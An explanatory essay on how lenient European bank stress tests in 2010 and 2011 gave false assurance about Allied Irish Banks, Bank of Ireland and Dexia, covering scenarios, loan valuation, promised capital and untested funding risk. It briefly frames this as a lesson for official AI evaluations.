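# False assurance from lenient bank stress tests and its warning for AI safety certification

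## How a bank stress test produces a public verdict

In a supervisory stress test, a public authority estimates whether banks would keep enough capital through a hypothetical crisis. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The authority usually publishes each bank's results, and investors, depositors and politicians tend to read a good result as an official statement that the bank is sound. From 2010 onwards, banks have several times failed within months of a reassuring round of tests.

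The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which advised the European Commission and worked to align national supervision, coordinated Europe's early stress tests. Its successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), took over in 2011. In the United States, the central bank, the Federal Reserve, tests the largest banks. Governments have since begun to evaluate AI systems, and the record of bank stress tests also bears on how much confidence an official pass in those evaluations can justify.

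### Losses and withdrawals

A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, and turns them into loans that borrowers repay over years. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, distinguishes two ways a bank can fail. If borrowers default, the bank's assets and capital shrink by the same amount, and once the capital is gone, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. If depositors and other lenders all demand their money at once, the bank can become illiquid, meaning it runs out of cash even though its loans are still good. A bank with plenty of capital can still be short of cash, because capital is a source of funding and the bank has already lent most of it out. Bankers often speak of "holding" capital, which wrongly suggests that it is cash set aside.

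*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses a small model to show how the two dangers make each other worse. A bank has cash C, loans L and deposits D, and each unit of loans eventually pays back θ. The bank can repay everyone as long as θL is at least D − C, so it is insolvent when θ falls below (D − C)/L. If depositors ask for more than C at once, a receiver takes over the bank and loses a fraction ρ of what the loans would have paid. Depositors who waited then get their money in full only if (1 − ρ)θL still covers D − C. When θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L), a run can therefore cause a solvent bank to fail, because anyone who expects the others to run does best to run too.

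A hypothetical bank with cash of 10, loans of 90, deposits of 92, capital of 8 and a ρ of 10% is insolvent if θ is below 0.91 and exposed to runs if θ is below 1.01. It could therefore face a run even if its borrowers repaid all their principal. If the owners replace 8 of the deposits with new capital, the two thresholds drop to 0.82 and 0.91.

More capital thus protects against both kinds of failure, but a test of capital measures only how far the bank is from insolvency, not how quickly it could lose its funding. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) stated that "liquidity risks were not directly stress tested". Covi and Škrinjarić's *Measuring the stability of the banking system* (2025) still described solvency and liquidity as "traditionally distinct dimensions in stress testing".

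Supervisors have fair historical grounds for concentrating on capital. Correia and colleagues studied 5,120 American bank failures between 1863 and 2024 and found that the banks typically had weak capital, poor earnings and mounting bad loans years before they failed, whether or not a run came at the end. For national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934, the money receivers collected from the assets covered only 75% of the debts on average, which suggests that most of these banks were already insolvent. Runs on solvent banks account for 8% of the failures before deposit insurance if failure itself destroyed no value, and for 22% if it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value. The estimate is imprecise because it depends so much on this assumption, but insolvency is the usual cause in either case. A run often determines when a bank fails. An insolvent bank can stay open for a long time if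 its depositors are inattentive, and a capital test gives little information about when they will notice.

### From the choice of banks to the final ratio

Supervisors first choose which banks to test. In 2010 CEBS selected each country's banks in descending order of size until they covered at least half of the national banking sector. The resulting 91 banks held 65% of the EU's banking assets. The Federal Reserve tested 32 banks in 2026, up from 22 the year before. Its *Background* (2026) to the results explains that the number rose mainly because a group of smaller banks takes part only every other year.

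The next input is each bank's starting accounts. Supervisors express a bank's strength as the ratio of its capital to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which assets assumed to be riskier count for more. The Tier 1 ratio uses a fairly broad measure of capital, while the Core Tier 1 ratio (now called common equity Tier 1) counts only the highest-quality part, chiefly ordinary shares and retained profits.

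The value of an asset in these accounts depends on which book the bank records it in. Banks record assets for sale in the trading book at market prices. They record loans and longer-term bonds in the banking book, typically at cost less any provision for expected or actual default. If the price of a bond drops from 100 to 85, a bank with the bond in its trading book reports a loss of 15, but a bank with it in its banking book may report no loss if it judges that the issuer will still pay. Farag and colleagues point out that in the second case the accounts overstate the bank's real ability to absorb losses.

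Any errors in these figures carry over into the stress test's results. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) assigns primary responsibility for the accuracy of the data to the banks and their national supervisors, and the authority also relied on them to judge the quality of the loans.

The next step is the adverse scenario, a hypothetical path of growth, unemployment, prices and interest rates, commonly over two or three years. By convention it should be "severe yet plausible", the phrase that *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) uses for best practice. For 2026 the Federal Reserve chose a recession in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

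Models turn the scenario into losses and income for each bank. For a loan or a bond in the banking book, the expected loss is roughly the amount at stake, times the probability of default, times the share the bank would lose after a default. In a 2011 example, the European Banking Authority used a default probability of 36.15% and a loss share of 40% for a government bond with the lowest rating short of default, which comes to a provision of around 15 on a holding of 100. For government bonds in the trading book, banks had to apply a cut in market value instead.

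Who runs the models matters. In the 2011 European test, banks did their own calculations under common rules, and supervisors challenged the results over three rounds. Some banks had projected that their interest income would rise in the simulated crisis, and the authority capped it at its 2010 level. The Federal Reserve runs its own models. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, credits this arrangement with giving supervisors an independent assessment of risk. Supervisors still depend on the banks for the data.

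The result is a projected capital ratio. Leaving taxes and dividends aside, the formula is:

final ratio = (starting capital + income before losses − losses) / final risk-weighted assets

A hypothetical bank starts with capital of 9. Over the scenario it earns 3 before losses, loses 5, and ends with risk-weighted assets of 110. Its final capital ratio is 7/110, or 6.4%, which is above the 5% pass mark, so it passes. If it loses 7 instead, the ratio is 5/110, or 4.5%, and it fails. A loss of 6.5 would put it exactly at the pass mark.

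Losses are only one of the terms that determine the result. In the European Banking Authority's 2011 test, the average Core Tier 1 ratio fell from 8.9% to 7.7%. Bad loans and other impairments lowered it by 3.6 percentage points and trading losses by 0.4, while income before losses raised it by 3.2. If that income had been a third lower, the average would have ended near 6.6%. The ratio's denominator, risk-weighted assets, grew by about 14% even though the authority held the size of the banks' balance sheets constant, because risk weights rise as borrowers weaken. This lowered the ratio by roughly another point. New capital and smaller items made up the rest of the change.

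The formula also leaves out timing. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), income before losses is $719 billion over nine quarters and charges for losses are about $718 billion, so the two nearly cancel. The combined ratio for the 32 banks starts at 12.8% and ends at 12.7%, but it falls to 11.2% in between, and a bank has to survive the low point before it can recover.

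### The pass mark and the announcement

Supervisors choose the pass mark, which is the capital ratio a bank must still have after the adverse scenario. In 2010 CEBS set it at a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6%, above the legal minimum of 4%, and stressed that the number was a benchmark for that exercise only. The EBA's 5% mark in 2011 was nearly as strict, because it used the narrower Core Tier 1 measure. Tier 1 capital in the EBA's sample was 17% larger than Core Tier 1, so for an average bank the new mark corresponded to about 5.9% on the old measure.

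A single pass mark turns a bank's projected capital ratio into a pass or a fail. In the European Banking Authority's results, eight banks fell below the 5% mark and another 16 finished between 5% and 6%, close enough that a modest error in the loss estimates could have changed their result. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve has instead used its results since 2020 to help set each bank's capital requirement, based on the projected fall in the bank's ratio plus a year of planned dividends. In 2026 the Federal Reserve left the existing requirements in place while it gathered public comment on its models.

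A stress test becomes a public verdict when supervisors publish its results, as American supervisors did for individual firms in their first test, in 2009. The documents are often careful. CEBS described its scenarios as "what-if" and asked for caution in reading the results, though it also wrote that they "suggest a rather strong resilience for the EU banking system as a whole". The headline tends to reach more people than the caution. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that large banks were "well positioned to weather a severe recession". Few depositors will look up the accompanying tables, where the lowest ratios range from 6.7% at one bank to 32.2% at another.

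### Four ways to a misleading pass

Suppose supervisors had good reason to fear a recession in which the invented bank that passed at 6.4% would lose 7. The bank would pass if they tested it against a milder recession in which it lost only 5. It would also pass with losses of 7 if the pass mark were only 4%. Outsiders can at least argue about this kind of leniency, provided the authority publishes the scenario and the pass mark.

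Wrong input data are harder to detect from outside. Suppose the scenario is tough enough and losses of 5 are correct, but the bank has overvalued its loans, so its starting capital is really 7 rather than 9. The true ratio is (7 + 3 − 5)/110, which is again 4.5%. A hidden loss of 2 has the same effect on the ratio as a scenario that is too mild by 2, but the remedy is different because someone has to examine the loans.

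Even if every number in the formula is right, the test can omit a dangerous risk. The formula has no term for withdrawals, so the bank can finish at 6.4% and still be unable to pay its depositors. Bonds in the banking book carry a less obvious risk. If the bank holds government bonds with a risk weight of zero and their market value falls by 2, the ratio stays at 6.4% for as long as the bank can keep them. If withdrawals force it to sell, it realizes the loss and the ratio falls to 4.5%.

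The remaining possibility is that supervisors never tested the bank, so nobody has computed a ratio for it. The misleading pass arises when people hear that "the banks" are sound and assume this one is included. In 2010, CEBS warned against extending its aggregate results to untested banks.

In practice the faults overlap. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) report suggested reasons why stress tests before the 2008 crisis produced so few warnings: scenarios that were not severe enough, important risks that the tests missed, and feedback effects. Feedback, in which troubled banks cut lending or sell assets and so deepen the crisis, is one of the risks the tests omitted.

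### False assurance and bad luck

False assurance is confidence, created by an official result, that exceeds what the test's evidence supports. Whether assurance was false depends on the evidence at the time of the result, not on what later happens to the bank. A bank that passes a careful test may still have the bad luck to fail because of an event that no reasonable test would have covered. Assurance from a worthless test is false even if the bank survives because the recession never arrives. Distinguishing these cases requires examining what supervisors knew at the time, or could have found out with ordinary effort, and how much they claimed.

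When a stress test misses a crisis, it is easy to blame bad luck afterwards, and sometimes that excuse is reasonable. Borio and colleagues note that the gap between interbank lending rates and a near-riskless benchmark had generally stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points before the crisis, then rose above 3 percentage points. Few people would have taken a scenario with such a large gap seriously beforehand. They nonetheless conclude that the tests of those years lulled policymakers and markets into "a false sense of security", and that this was not bad luck. In 43 banking crises across 30 countries, the crisis generally began before output had fallen much. Shocks of ordinary size were bringing down fragile systems, and the models could not reproduce that fragility. On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient",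 but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

Harsher scenarios alone would not have solved the problem. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a common pre-crisis test of asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid from pools of mortgages and other loans. Analysts had little history for these products, so they treated them like corporate bonds with the same rating. The reconstruction applied the highest default rates ever observed for such corporate bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times the worst annual return since 1990. The simulated losses were still well below the real ones for every rating except the top one, AAA. The error was to treat the new securities like older bonds, when it was clear before the crisis that there was no data on how the new ones would perform in one.

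## Mild scenarios and unverified loan losses in the Irish case of 2010

On 23 July 2010 CEBS announced that 84 of the 91 banks in its test would still have a Tier 1 ratio of at least 6% after a second recession. The other seven were a combined €3.5 billion short. RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* lists them as five Spanish savings banks, Germany's Hypo Real Estate and Greece's ATEbank. Both Irish banks in the sample, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, passed. In November the Irish government accepted a rescue programme from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The following March the Central Bank of Ireland ordered AIB to raise €13.3 billion, nearly four times the shortfall CEBS had found across all 91 banks.

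### A recession that barely touched Ireland

In the adverse scenario, euro-area output fell by 0.2% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011, after an actual fall of 4.1% in 2009. CEBS thought the scenario "severe enough" because forecasters then expected a recovery, so the scenario left output about three percentage points below the benchmark over the two years. In the scenario, the banks earned €508 billion before losses over those years and lost €566 billion, so earnings covered about nine-tenths of the losses.

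Ireland's version of the scenario was slightly milder than the average. In it, Irish output fell by 2.1% in 2010 and grew by 1.0% in 2011, a total of 2.3 points below the Irish benchmark over the two years. Unemployment at the end of 2011 was 13.7%, compared with 13.2% in the benchmark. The actual Irish economy had shrunk by 7.1% in 2009.

The European Central Bank (ECB) then estimated how much more often borrowers would default. For Irish mortgages, the estimated probability of default in 2011 was 3.6% higher than in 2009, compared with 20.8% higher for the euro area and 36.2% for Germany. These are relative increases, so an Irish mortgage with a 5% chance of defaulting in 2009 would have a 5.18% chance in the simulated crisis.

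A small increase is less absurd than it looks, because Irish defaults were already high. If a euro-area mortgage has a 2% chance of default, an increase of 20.8% brings it to 2.4%, still less than half of the hypothetical Irish figure. But this defence holds only if the Irish starting level was right. The ECB encouraged national supervisors to apply its percentage changes to their own estimates for 2009, and supervisors could let the largest banks use internal models. Supervisors questioned one another's parameters at a joint meeting, but the process CEBS describes has no step at which an outsider examined the loan files.

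The ECB's models related defaults to output, unemployment and long-term interest rates, but left out house prices. National supervisors supplied the property assumptions separately. For Ireland, the adverse scenario had house prices falling by 17% in 2010 and 5% in 2011, or about 21% in total. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) estimates the actual fall in 2010 at 15.5%, and the bank's *PCAR 2011 Review* (2012) gives 16.7% for 2011, for a combined fall of about 30%. The scenario was close to the actual fall for 2010, which was already under way, but much too mild for 2011.

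Irish gross domestic product fell by only 0.2% in 2010, according to the Central Bank of Ireland, a better result than in the adverse scenario. A harsher path for output would therefore have made the test tougher without focusing it on the loans that were going bad. Gross domestic product includes the profits of foreign companies that export from Ireland, which do little to help Irish households and builders repay their banks. Gross national product, which excludes these profits, fell by 3.0%.

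### Two narrow passes

Bank of Ireland finished the test with a ratio of 7.1%, €933 million above the pass mark, and AIB finished with 6.5%, €352 million above it. Their ratios would have been 7.8% and 7.4% under the common European rules, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*, but the Irish regulator had added further losses on property loans. Many of these loans were due to go to the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA), a state body that bought property loans from the banks at a discount. In The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*, Matthew Elderfield, the financial regulator, said the test was set at "a severe stress level".

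The Irish authorities had gone beyond what CEBS asked of them. They had also run a national test in March 2010 and used it to set capital targets for both banks. Their mistake was to rely on property loss estimates that NAMA's purchases would soon make out of date.

AIB's pass also depended on capital it had not yet raised, which CEBS let banks count if they had announced it by 1 July 2010. Bank of Ireland had completed its capital raising in June, but AIB still had to find €7.4 billion. It planned to do so by selling its Polish bank, its stake in the American bank M&T and its British business, and by issuing new shares.

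A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that without this plan AIB would have ended the test with no capital. If €352 million is about half a percentage point, AIB's risk-weighted assets after the stress were around €70 billion, and 6.5% of that is about €4.6 billion of capital, less than the €7.4 billion AIB had yet to raise. The calculation is crude, partly because the planned sales would have reduced risk-weighted assets. RTÉ reported on the day that AIB's result depended on the plan and that the government might have to step in if it failed, but AIB was still listed among the banks that had passed.

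AIB and Bank of Ireland were also the only Irish banks in the sample. They made up almost 53% of the country's retail banking, enough to meet CEBS's 50% rule. The sample left out Anglo Irish Bank, a property lender that the state had already nationalised, and Irish Nationwide, a building society. By March 2011 the authorities were winding down both lenders' loan books.

### From July to the rescue

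The estimates of losses on property loans were the first to prove too low, and on 30 September the central bank revised the banks' capital needs as a result. It also announced, in a statement that ForexLive reproduced, that land and development loans of between €5 million and €20 million would stay with the banks instead of going to NAMA. AIB and Bank of Ireland had to make provisions on these loans at either the loss rate from the earlier Irish test or the average discount at which NAMA was buying larger loans, whichever was higher. NAMA's discounts in 2010 averaged about 60%, so NAMA might pay €40 for every €100 of a loan's value in a bank's accounts.

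Meanwhile the banks were losing their funding. At the end of 2010 the four main surviving Irish banks had €255.6 billion of loans and only €142.1 billion of deposits, and they had borrowed most of the difference from other institutions. From mid-2010 these lenders increasingly took their money back as it fell due, despite a government guarantee, because they had begun to doubt the government's finances too. CEBS had not tested for withdrawals of this kind.

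AIB ended 2010 with a Core Tier 1 ratio of 3.7%. Core Tier 1 is a narrower measure than the one CEBS used, but AIB reached this level in one year of a recession milder than the simulated one. *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (Mail & Guardian, 29 November 2010) reported that the two banks that had passed in July were waiting for bailouts.

### Opening the loan files

As part of the rescue agreement, the central bank tested AIB, Bank of Ireland, EBS Building Society and Irish Life & Permanent again in early 2011. It hired BlackRock Solutions, which specialises in estimating loan losses, to examine about €274 billion of loans in three months. The central bank did not let BlackRock see the banks' own loss estimates, and it appointed the Boston Consulting Group to check BlackRock's work.

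For mortgages, BlackRock built statistical models from individual loan records, giving great weight to the size of each loan relative to the current value of the house. In their own models, the banks relied more on employment. They assumed that if they were patient with struggling borrowers, loans would recover as jobs returned, however far the house had fallen in value. BlackRock had few Irish repossessions to learn from, so it assumed that Irish lenders would eventually repossess homes about as often as British ones.

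Commercial property loans needed more manual review. BlackRock's staff assessed 75% by value of the loans above €50 million, treating each as though they were deciding whether to grant it. They reviewed 200 others individually and modelled most of the rest from the rent and value of each property. Much of the necessary information existed only on paper, and some was missing or wrong. If a loan had too little information, BlackRock assigned it the loss rate of similar loans.

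Accountants who checked the banks' records at the same time found that the loan data matched the banks' accounts to within 0.02%, and that none of the gaps in the paperwork seemed likely to change the losses much. The earlier figures were therefore wrong mainly because of misjudgements about what borrowers would repay and what their property would sell for. An audit of whether the banks had copied their data correctly would have missed these errors.

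The Central Bank of Ireland published the banks' forecasts next to its own, which it derived from BlackRock's. Both cover the three years to the end of 2013 and include provisions that the banks had already made.

| Losses, € billion | Base scenario | Stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' own forecasts | 17.0 | 22.2 |
| Central bank, using BlackRock's work | 20.0 | 27.7 |

Moving from the base to the stress scenario raises projected loan losses by €5.2 billion on the banks' figures and by €7.7 billion on BlackRock's. BlackRock's estimate exceeds the banks' by €3.0 billion in the base scenario and €5.5 billion under stress. The gap is wider under stress because the value of the collateral matters most when many borrowers default, so a mild scenario also hides weak loan valuations.

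Almost all of the €5.5 billion came from property. BlackRock's work raised the stress losses on mortgages and on commercial property by €3.2 billion each. For loans to companies, the banks had forecast €1.2 billion more in losses than BlackRock did. The difference was only partly a correction of the banks' errors, because the central bank wanted estimates that ignored Ireland's history of few repossessions. A bank that expected this history to continue could reasonably forecast smaller losses.

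CEBS did not have time for such work in 2010. It decided in June to extend the test from 26 banks to a much wider group, and published the results in July. The Irish authorities were better placed to do it because they had been studying the same two banks since the start of the year.

### Where the €24 billion came from

The central bank's calculation for the four banks, in billions of euros, begins with their Core Tier 1 capital at the end of 2010. It adds existing provisions, three years of operating profit and capital increases completed since the start of 2011. It then subtracts the stress losses on loans and the losses from selling assets:

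13.3 + 9.9 + 3.9 + 3.5 − 27.7 − 13.2 = −10.3

The four banks would have ended 2013 with negative Core Tier 1 capital. They needed €18.7 billion to reach the pass mark, a Core Tier 1 ratio of 6%, which was equivalent to €8.4 billion of capital. The central bank added €5.3 billion of buffers, partly to cover losses after 2013, bringing the total to €24.0 billion. AIB's share was €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland's was €5.2 billion.

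Only part of this amount can fairly be treated as error in the July test. Honohan (2011), then the central bank's governor, attributed it in *Additional capital requirements for four Irish banks* to three causes of roughly equal weight: BlackRock's loan losses, the cost of asset sales, and the higher minimum together with the buffers. Raising the central bank's own minimum Core Tier 1 ratio from 4% in 2010 to 6% added €2.8 billion. The buffers brought this to €8.1 billion, a third of the total.

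The new scenario was also much harsher. It assumed that Irish output would fall by 1.6% in 2011, where CEBS had assumed growth of 1.0%, and that house prices would fall by 17.4% in 2011 and 18.8% in 2012. The test covered three years instead of two. ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks* gives the base forecast for growth in 2011 as 0.9%, so in March 2011 the authorities expected about the growth that CEBS had called adverse the previous July. The same report mentions complaints in Ireland that parts of the new stress scenario were close to what was already happening.

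The July test included no such asset sales. Under the rescue programme the four banks had to cut their loans from 180% of deposits to 122.5%, and a bank that sells loans in a hurry gets less than their book value. The €13.2 billion results largely from the banks' dependence on borrowed funding.

Without the forced sales and buffers, the four banks would have ended 2013 with €2.9 billion of capital, €5.5 billion short of the 6% mark and €2.7 billion short of the old 4% one. Even this overstates their capital, because it leaves out losses from defaults on loans that they would have kept instead of selling. The figures cover two banks that CEBS never tested, so they cannot be compared directly with the July surpluses. But they do indicate that a harsher scenario and an outside review of the loans were enough to turn a pass into a failure, even without the rescue programme's added requirements.

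According to the Central Bank of Ireland, AIB's €13.3 billion requirement included capital that the bank still had to raise from the 2010 exercises. The outstanding amount was €4.2 billion for AIB and EBS together.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) changed the treatment of promised capital in its July 2011 test. According to an EBA note, the result sheet for AIB includes a calculation that leaves out any capital raised after 31 December 2010. The Irish banks' combined Core Tier 1 ratio in the adverse scenario was −0.1% without the new capital and 9.8% with it. If CEBS had published both figures for AIB a year earlier, readers could have seen how much AIB's pass depended on capital it had not yet raised.

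In a statement on MerrionStreet, the government's news service, Ireland's finance minister treated the 2011 European result as confirmation of the central bank's March exercise. It was weak confirmation, because the central bank had deliberately used much the same scenario and methods as the European test. The European test was also easier in some respects. Its pass mark was 5% instead of 6%, and it covered two years instead of three, according to AIB's *European Banking Authority Stress Test* (2011).

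### Whether the 2011 figures were too high

The central bank never presented €24 billion as its best estimate of what the banks would need. Honohan explained that the banks had to hold more capital than they otherwise would because foreign lenders were so sceptical, and he thought the projected losses were unlikely. One could therefore argue that the July test was about right and that the later figure was set high to reassure the bond markets.

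The central bank's follow-up study, published in March 2013, provides mixed evidence on this argument. It covers the first 18 months of the three-year period, up to June 2012.

The allowance for asset sales was far too large. The banks had lost €3.4 billion on disposals and property loans meant for NAMA, compared with €13.2 billion in the stress scenario. Bank of Ireland, which had almost finished its sales, got better prices than the central bank had assumed. But losses were also lower because the government dropped the transfer of smaller property loans to NAMA, and Permanent TSB (formerly Irish Life & Permanent) had postponed most of its sales.

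Halfway through the three-year period, however, the banks had already made new provisions of €11.3 billion for loan losses. That was 112% of what the Central Bank of Ireland had expected for all three years in the base scenario, and 63% of the amount in the stress scenario. The central bank cautions against projecting this pace forward, because new rules in December 2011 had made banks recognise losses sooner. That caution applies less to defaults. AIB's mortgages in default, including those it had written off, came to €8.2 billion, compared with the €8.6 billion that the stress scenario implied by the end of 2013. Yet the economy was, on most measures, doing better than in the stress scenario.

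The clearest test of whether the March 2011 capital requirement was excessive is to subtract the capital AIB gained because of it. In June 2012 AIB, which had by then absorbed EBS, had Core Tier 1 capital of €14.0 billion, or 17.3% of its risk-weighted assets. As a result of the requirement, €11.1 billion of this had come from the government and €2.1 billion from AIB buying back its own debt below face value. Without these gains AIB would have had about €0.8 billion, a ratio of roughly 1%. The requirement was therefore not excessive for AIB, because ordinary bad luck would have been enough to make the bank insolvent without the added capital.

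The July test looks better in Bank of Ireland's case. The bank had €8.6 billion of Core Tier 1 capital, a ratio of 14%, and had raised €4.2 billion since the March exercise. Without that money its ratio would have been about 7.2%, still above the pass mark. It had also made only 36% of the provisions in its stress scenario, against 82% at AIB. The two Irish passes were therefore not equally wrong, although Bank of Ireland too had lost much of its market funding and was relying on the central bank for cash.

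Bank of Ireland's low provisions may partly reflect slowness in admitting losses. In a review of the banks' balance sheets in late 2013, the central bank asked it to set aside more. According to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland 'needs to make extra loan loss provisions'*, its capital ratio under the review fell from 13.8% to 9.85%, though the bank expected to stay above 10%.

Outside estimates did not find the loan losses projected in March 2011 excessive either. *Irish mortgage arrears analysis* (2012), by the Dublin stockbroker Davy, calculated that mortgage losses could exceed the central bank's stress figure by up to €1 billion in its base case and by €2.5 billion in its adverse case. Davy thought the banks could bear this with the capital they had by then. Permanent TSB, however, ran short again, although the central bank had designed the 2011 exercise to leave no doubt about the bank's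 capital. According to RTÉ, the ECB found in 2014 that Permanent TSB lacked €855 million in a new adverse scenario.

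## Funding risk and sovereign debt in the Dexia case of 2011

The EBA published its first stress test on 15 July 2011, nearly eight months after the Irish rescue. Eight of the 90 banks fell below the 5% pass mark, and together they were €2.5 billion short. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments, scored 10.4%. Less than three months later, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's main deposit-taking subsidiary, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg promised to guarantee Dexia's borrowing.

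Dexia's loans were mostly good, but it failed because other institutions stopped lending to it, a possibility the EBA's scenario did not include. A mild scenario and optimistic loan valuations, which explain much of what went wrong in Ireland, therefore explain little of Dexia's failure.

### Eight failures instead of twenty

The European Banking Authority's (EBA) adverse scenario put output 4 percentage points below the forecast. Banks' provisions for losses were about €200 billion a year, as if the bad year of 2009 had happened twice in a row. The EBA gave banks until the end of April 2011 to raise capital that would count towards the result. Based on capital at the end of 2010, the test would have left 20 banks below the 5% capital threshold, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. By the deadline, banks had raised about €50 billion, some of it from governments, and only eight still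 failed.

The extra capital was a real improvement and may be the most useful result of the exercise. But the published shortfall of €2.5 billion measured only the gap that remained after that capital was counted. The banks also still relied on earlier government rescues, which had supplied about €160 billion of the roughly €1 trillion of capital they held at the start of the test. Without that money, 18 of them would have started below the pass mark.

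### Government bonds without a default

By July 2011 Greece, Ireland and Portugal depended on rescue loans, and investors doubted that Greece would repay its bonds in full. The EBA's stress test assumed a fall in the market value of government bonds in the trading book, which cost the whole sample of banks €10.5 billion. In the banking book, banks only had to add provisions based on each country's credit rating, which cost about €11.5 billion.

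No government defaulted in the stress test scenario. The European Banking Authority justified this by citing the European Union's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. The provision for losses was only about 15% even on the weakest bonds. Syed Kamall, a British member of the European Parliament, called this wrong in City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*, because investors had been warning of a 50% loss on Greek debt.

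The European Banking Authority (EBA) also argued that direct losses on Greek government debt would fall mainly on banks in the weakest countries, where rescue programmes could cover them. Banks in the sample held €98.2 billion of this debt, and Greek banks held 67% of that. The EBA added that indirect effects, including funding trouble at a wider range of banks, might be more significant, but it did not estimate them.

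Dexia's results show how much it mattered whether government bonds were in the trading book or the banking book. The bank's announcement, *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011), reports that falling government bond prices cost the trading book €4 million over two years in the test. Provisions against government bonds in the banking book rose from €3 million to €765 million, or 1.3% of the €57.5 billion of government bonds Dexia held at the end of 2010.

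The 2010 test was even weaker because it applied the sovereign shock only to the trading book. According to the Cour des comptes' *Dexia* (2013), a report by France's public audit court, supervisors chose this limit deliberately, and it greatly reduced the estimate of Dexia's risk. The EBA's provisions for the banking book were meant to correct the problem, but Dexia passed anyway.

### The price of funding and the supply of it

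The EBA treated funding only as a cost. In its scenario, market interest rates rose and lenders charged weaker banks an extra premium. Under these assumptions, Dexia's average cost of funding rose from 2.07% in 2010 to 4.72% in 2012. This serious shock helps explain why its projected operating profit before loan losses fell from €1.6 billion to less than €0.5 billion a year.

The stress test assumed that Dexia could always borrow, though at a higher interest rate. The EBA held each bank's balance sheet constant, so every loan that came due was replaced by a new one. The formula for the capital ratio can easily account for higher interest, which lowers income, but not for a lender who refuses to lend at any rate, because the bank must then raise cash by selling assets or pledging them to someone else. To model this, the EBA would have had to drop the constant balance sheet and decide which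 assets banks would sell, at what prices, and how much central banks would help.

Banks in the sample got 42% of their funding from financial markets and from one another, and more than half of this money was due for repayment before the end of 2012. The European Banking Authority had good reason to worry about this funding, and said it was "particularly concerned" about short-term borrowing abroad and in foreign currencies. It left the remedy to national authorities, which it said were working on longer maturities, larger buffers and contingency plans.

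### A comfortable pass

Dexia began the test with €17.0 billion of Core Tier 1 capital and €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1%. Over the two years it earned €1.4 billion before loan losses and lost €3.1 billion on loans and other assets. After taxes and smaller items, it ended with €15.2 billion of capital and €146.4 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10.4%. Dexia needed €7.3 billion to pass, so it had €7.9 billion to spare.

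This result relied partly on sales that had not yet happened. After Dexia's first rescue in 2008, the European Commission had made it agree to shrink, and the EBA counted the planned reductions in its test. Without them, Dexia's final ratio would have been 9.3%, still an easy pass. The plan included selling Crediop, an Italian subsidiary, by the end of 2012, but the Cour des comptes found that Dexia still owned it in 2013. AIB's result a year earlier had similarly included promised capital that the bank did not yet have.

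Dexia announced that it did not need to raise capital and described the EBA's assumptions as very prudent, especially those about government debt, local authorities and funding costs. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* confirmed the result and said that the assumptions and methods were "intended to restore confidence in the resilience of the banks tested".

The EBA asked national supervisors to follow up on banks that had passed with capital ratios close to 5% and also held large amounts of bonds from troubled governments. In mid-2011 Dexia owned about €21 billion of bonds from Italy, Greece, Portugal, Spain and Ireland, more than its entire Core Tier 1 capital. According to the Cour des comptes, this was the highest proportion among nine large European banks. But the recommendation did not apply to Dexia, because its capital ratio of 10.4% was well above the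 5% pass mark.

### From long loans to overnight borrowing

A month after the collapse, Dexia's chairman and its chief executive testified before a special committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2011). Pierre Mariani, the chief executive, said that the bank's assets often ran for more than 20 years, while much of its funding came due in less than a year. This was profitable as long as short-term interest rates were low and lenders kept renewing their loans. In the autumn of 2008 the lenders stopped, and the three governments rescued Dexia with €6 billion of new capital and guaranteed its borrowing.

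Mariani and the chairman, Jean-Luc Dehaene, took over at that point. Between October 2008 and June 2011 they cut the amount Dexia had to refinance within a year from €260 billion to €96 billion. This was better than the target for the end of 2011, but still more than five times the bank's Core Tier 1 capital.

The next withdrawal of funding began before the EBA published its results. The rating agency Moody's put Dexia under review for a downgrade in March 2011, and Standard & Poor's followed in May. Mariani testified that Dexia lost close to €25 billion of unsecured American funding almost immediately after the May announcement. The Cour des comptes gives the loss as €22 billion and places it in the summer. In both accounts, the threat of a downgrade was enough to cause the withdrawal, although the agencies left the ratings at favourable levels in July.

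Dexia replaced the money with secured loans, which require the borrower to pledge bonds or other assets that the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay. From August, such loans made up more than 70% of its short-term funding. Each loan used up assets that Dexia could otherwise have pledged later. The bank had not sold more of its government bonds partly because it needed them as security for loans from the ECB. Selling would also have turned paper losses into real ones, and France's economy minister had asked banks to keep their holdings for the sake of the euro area.

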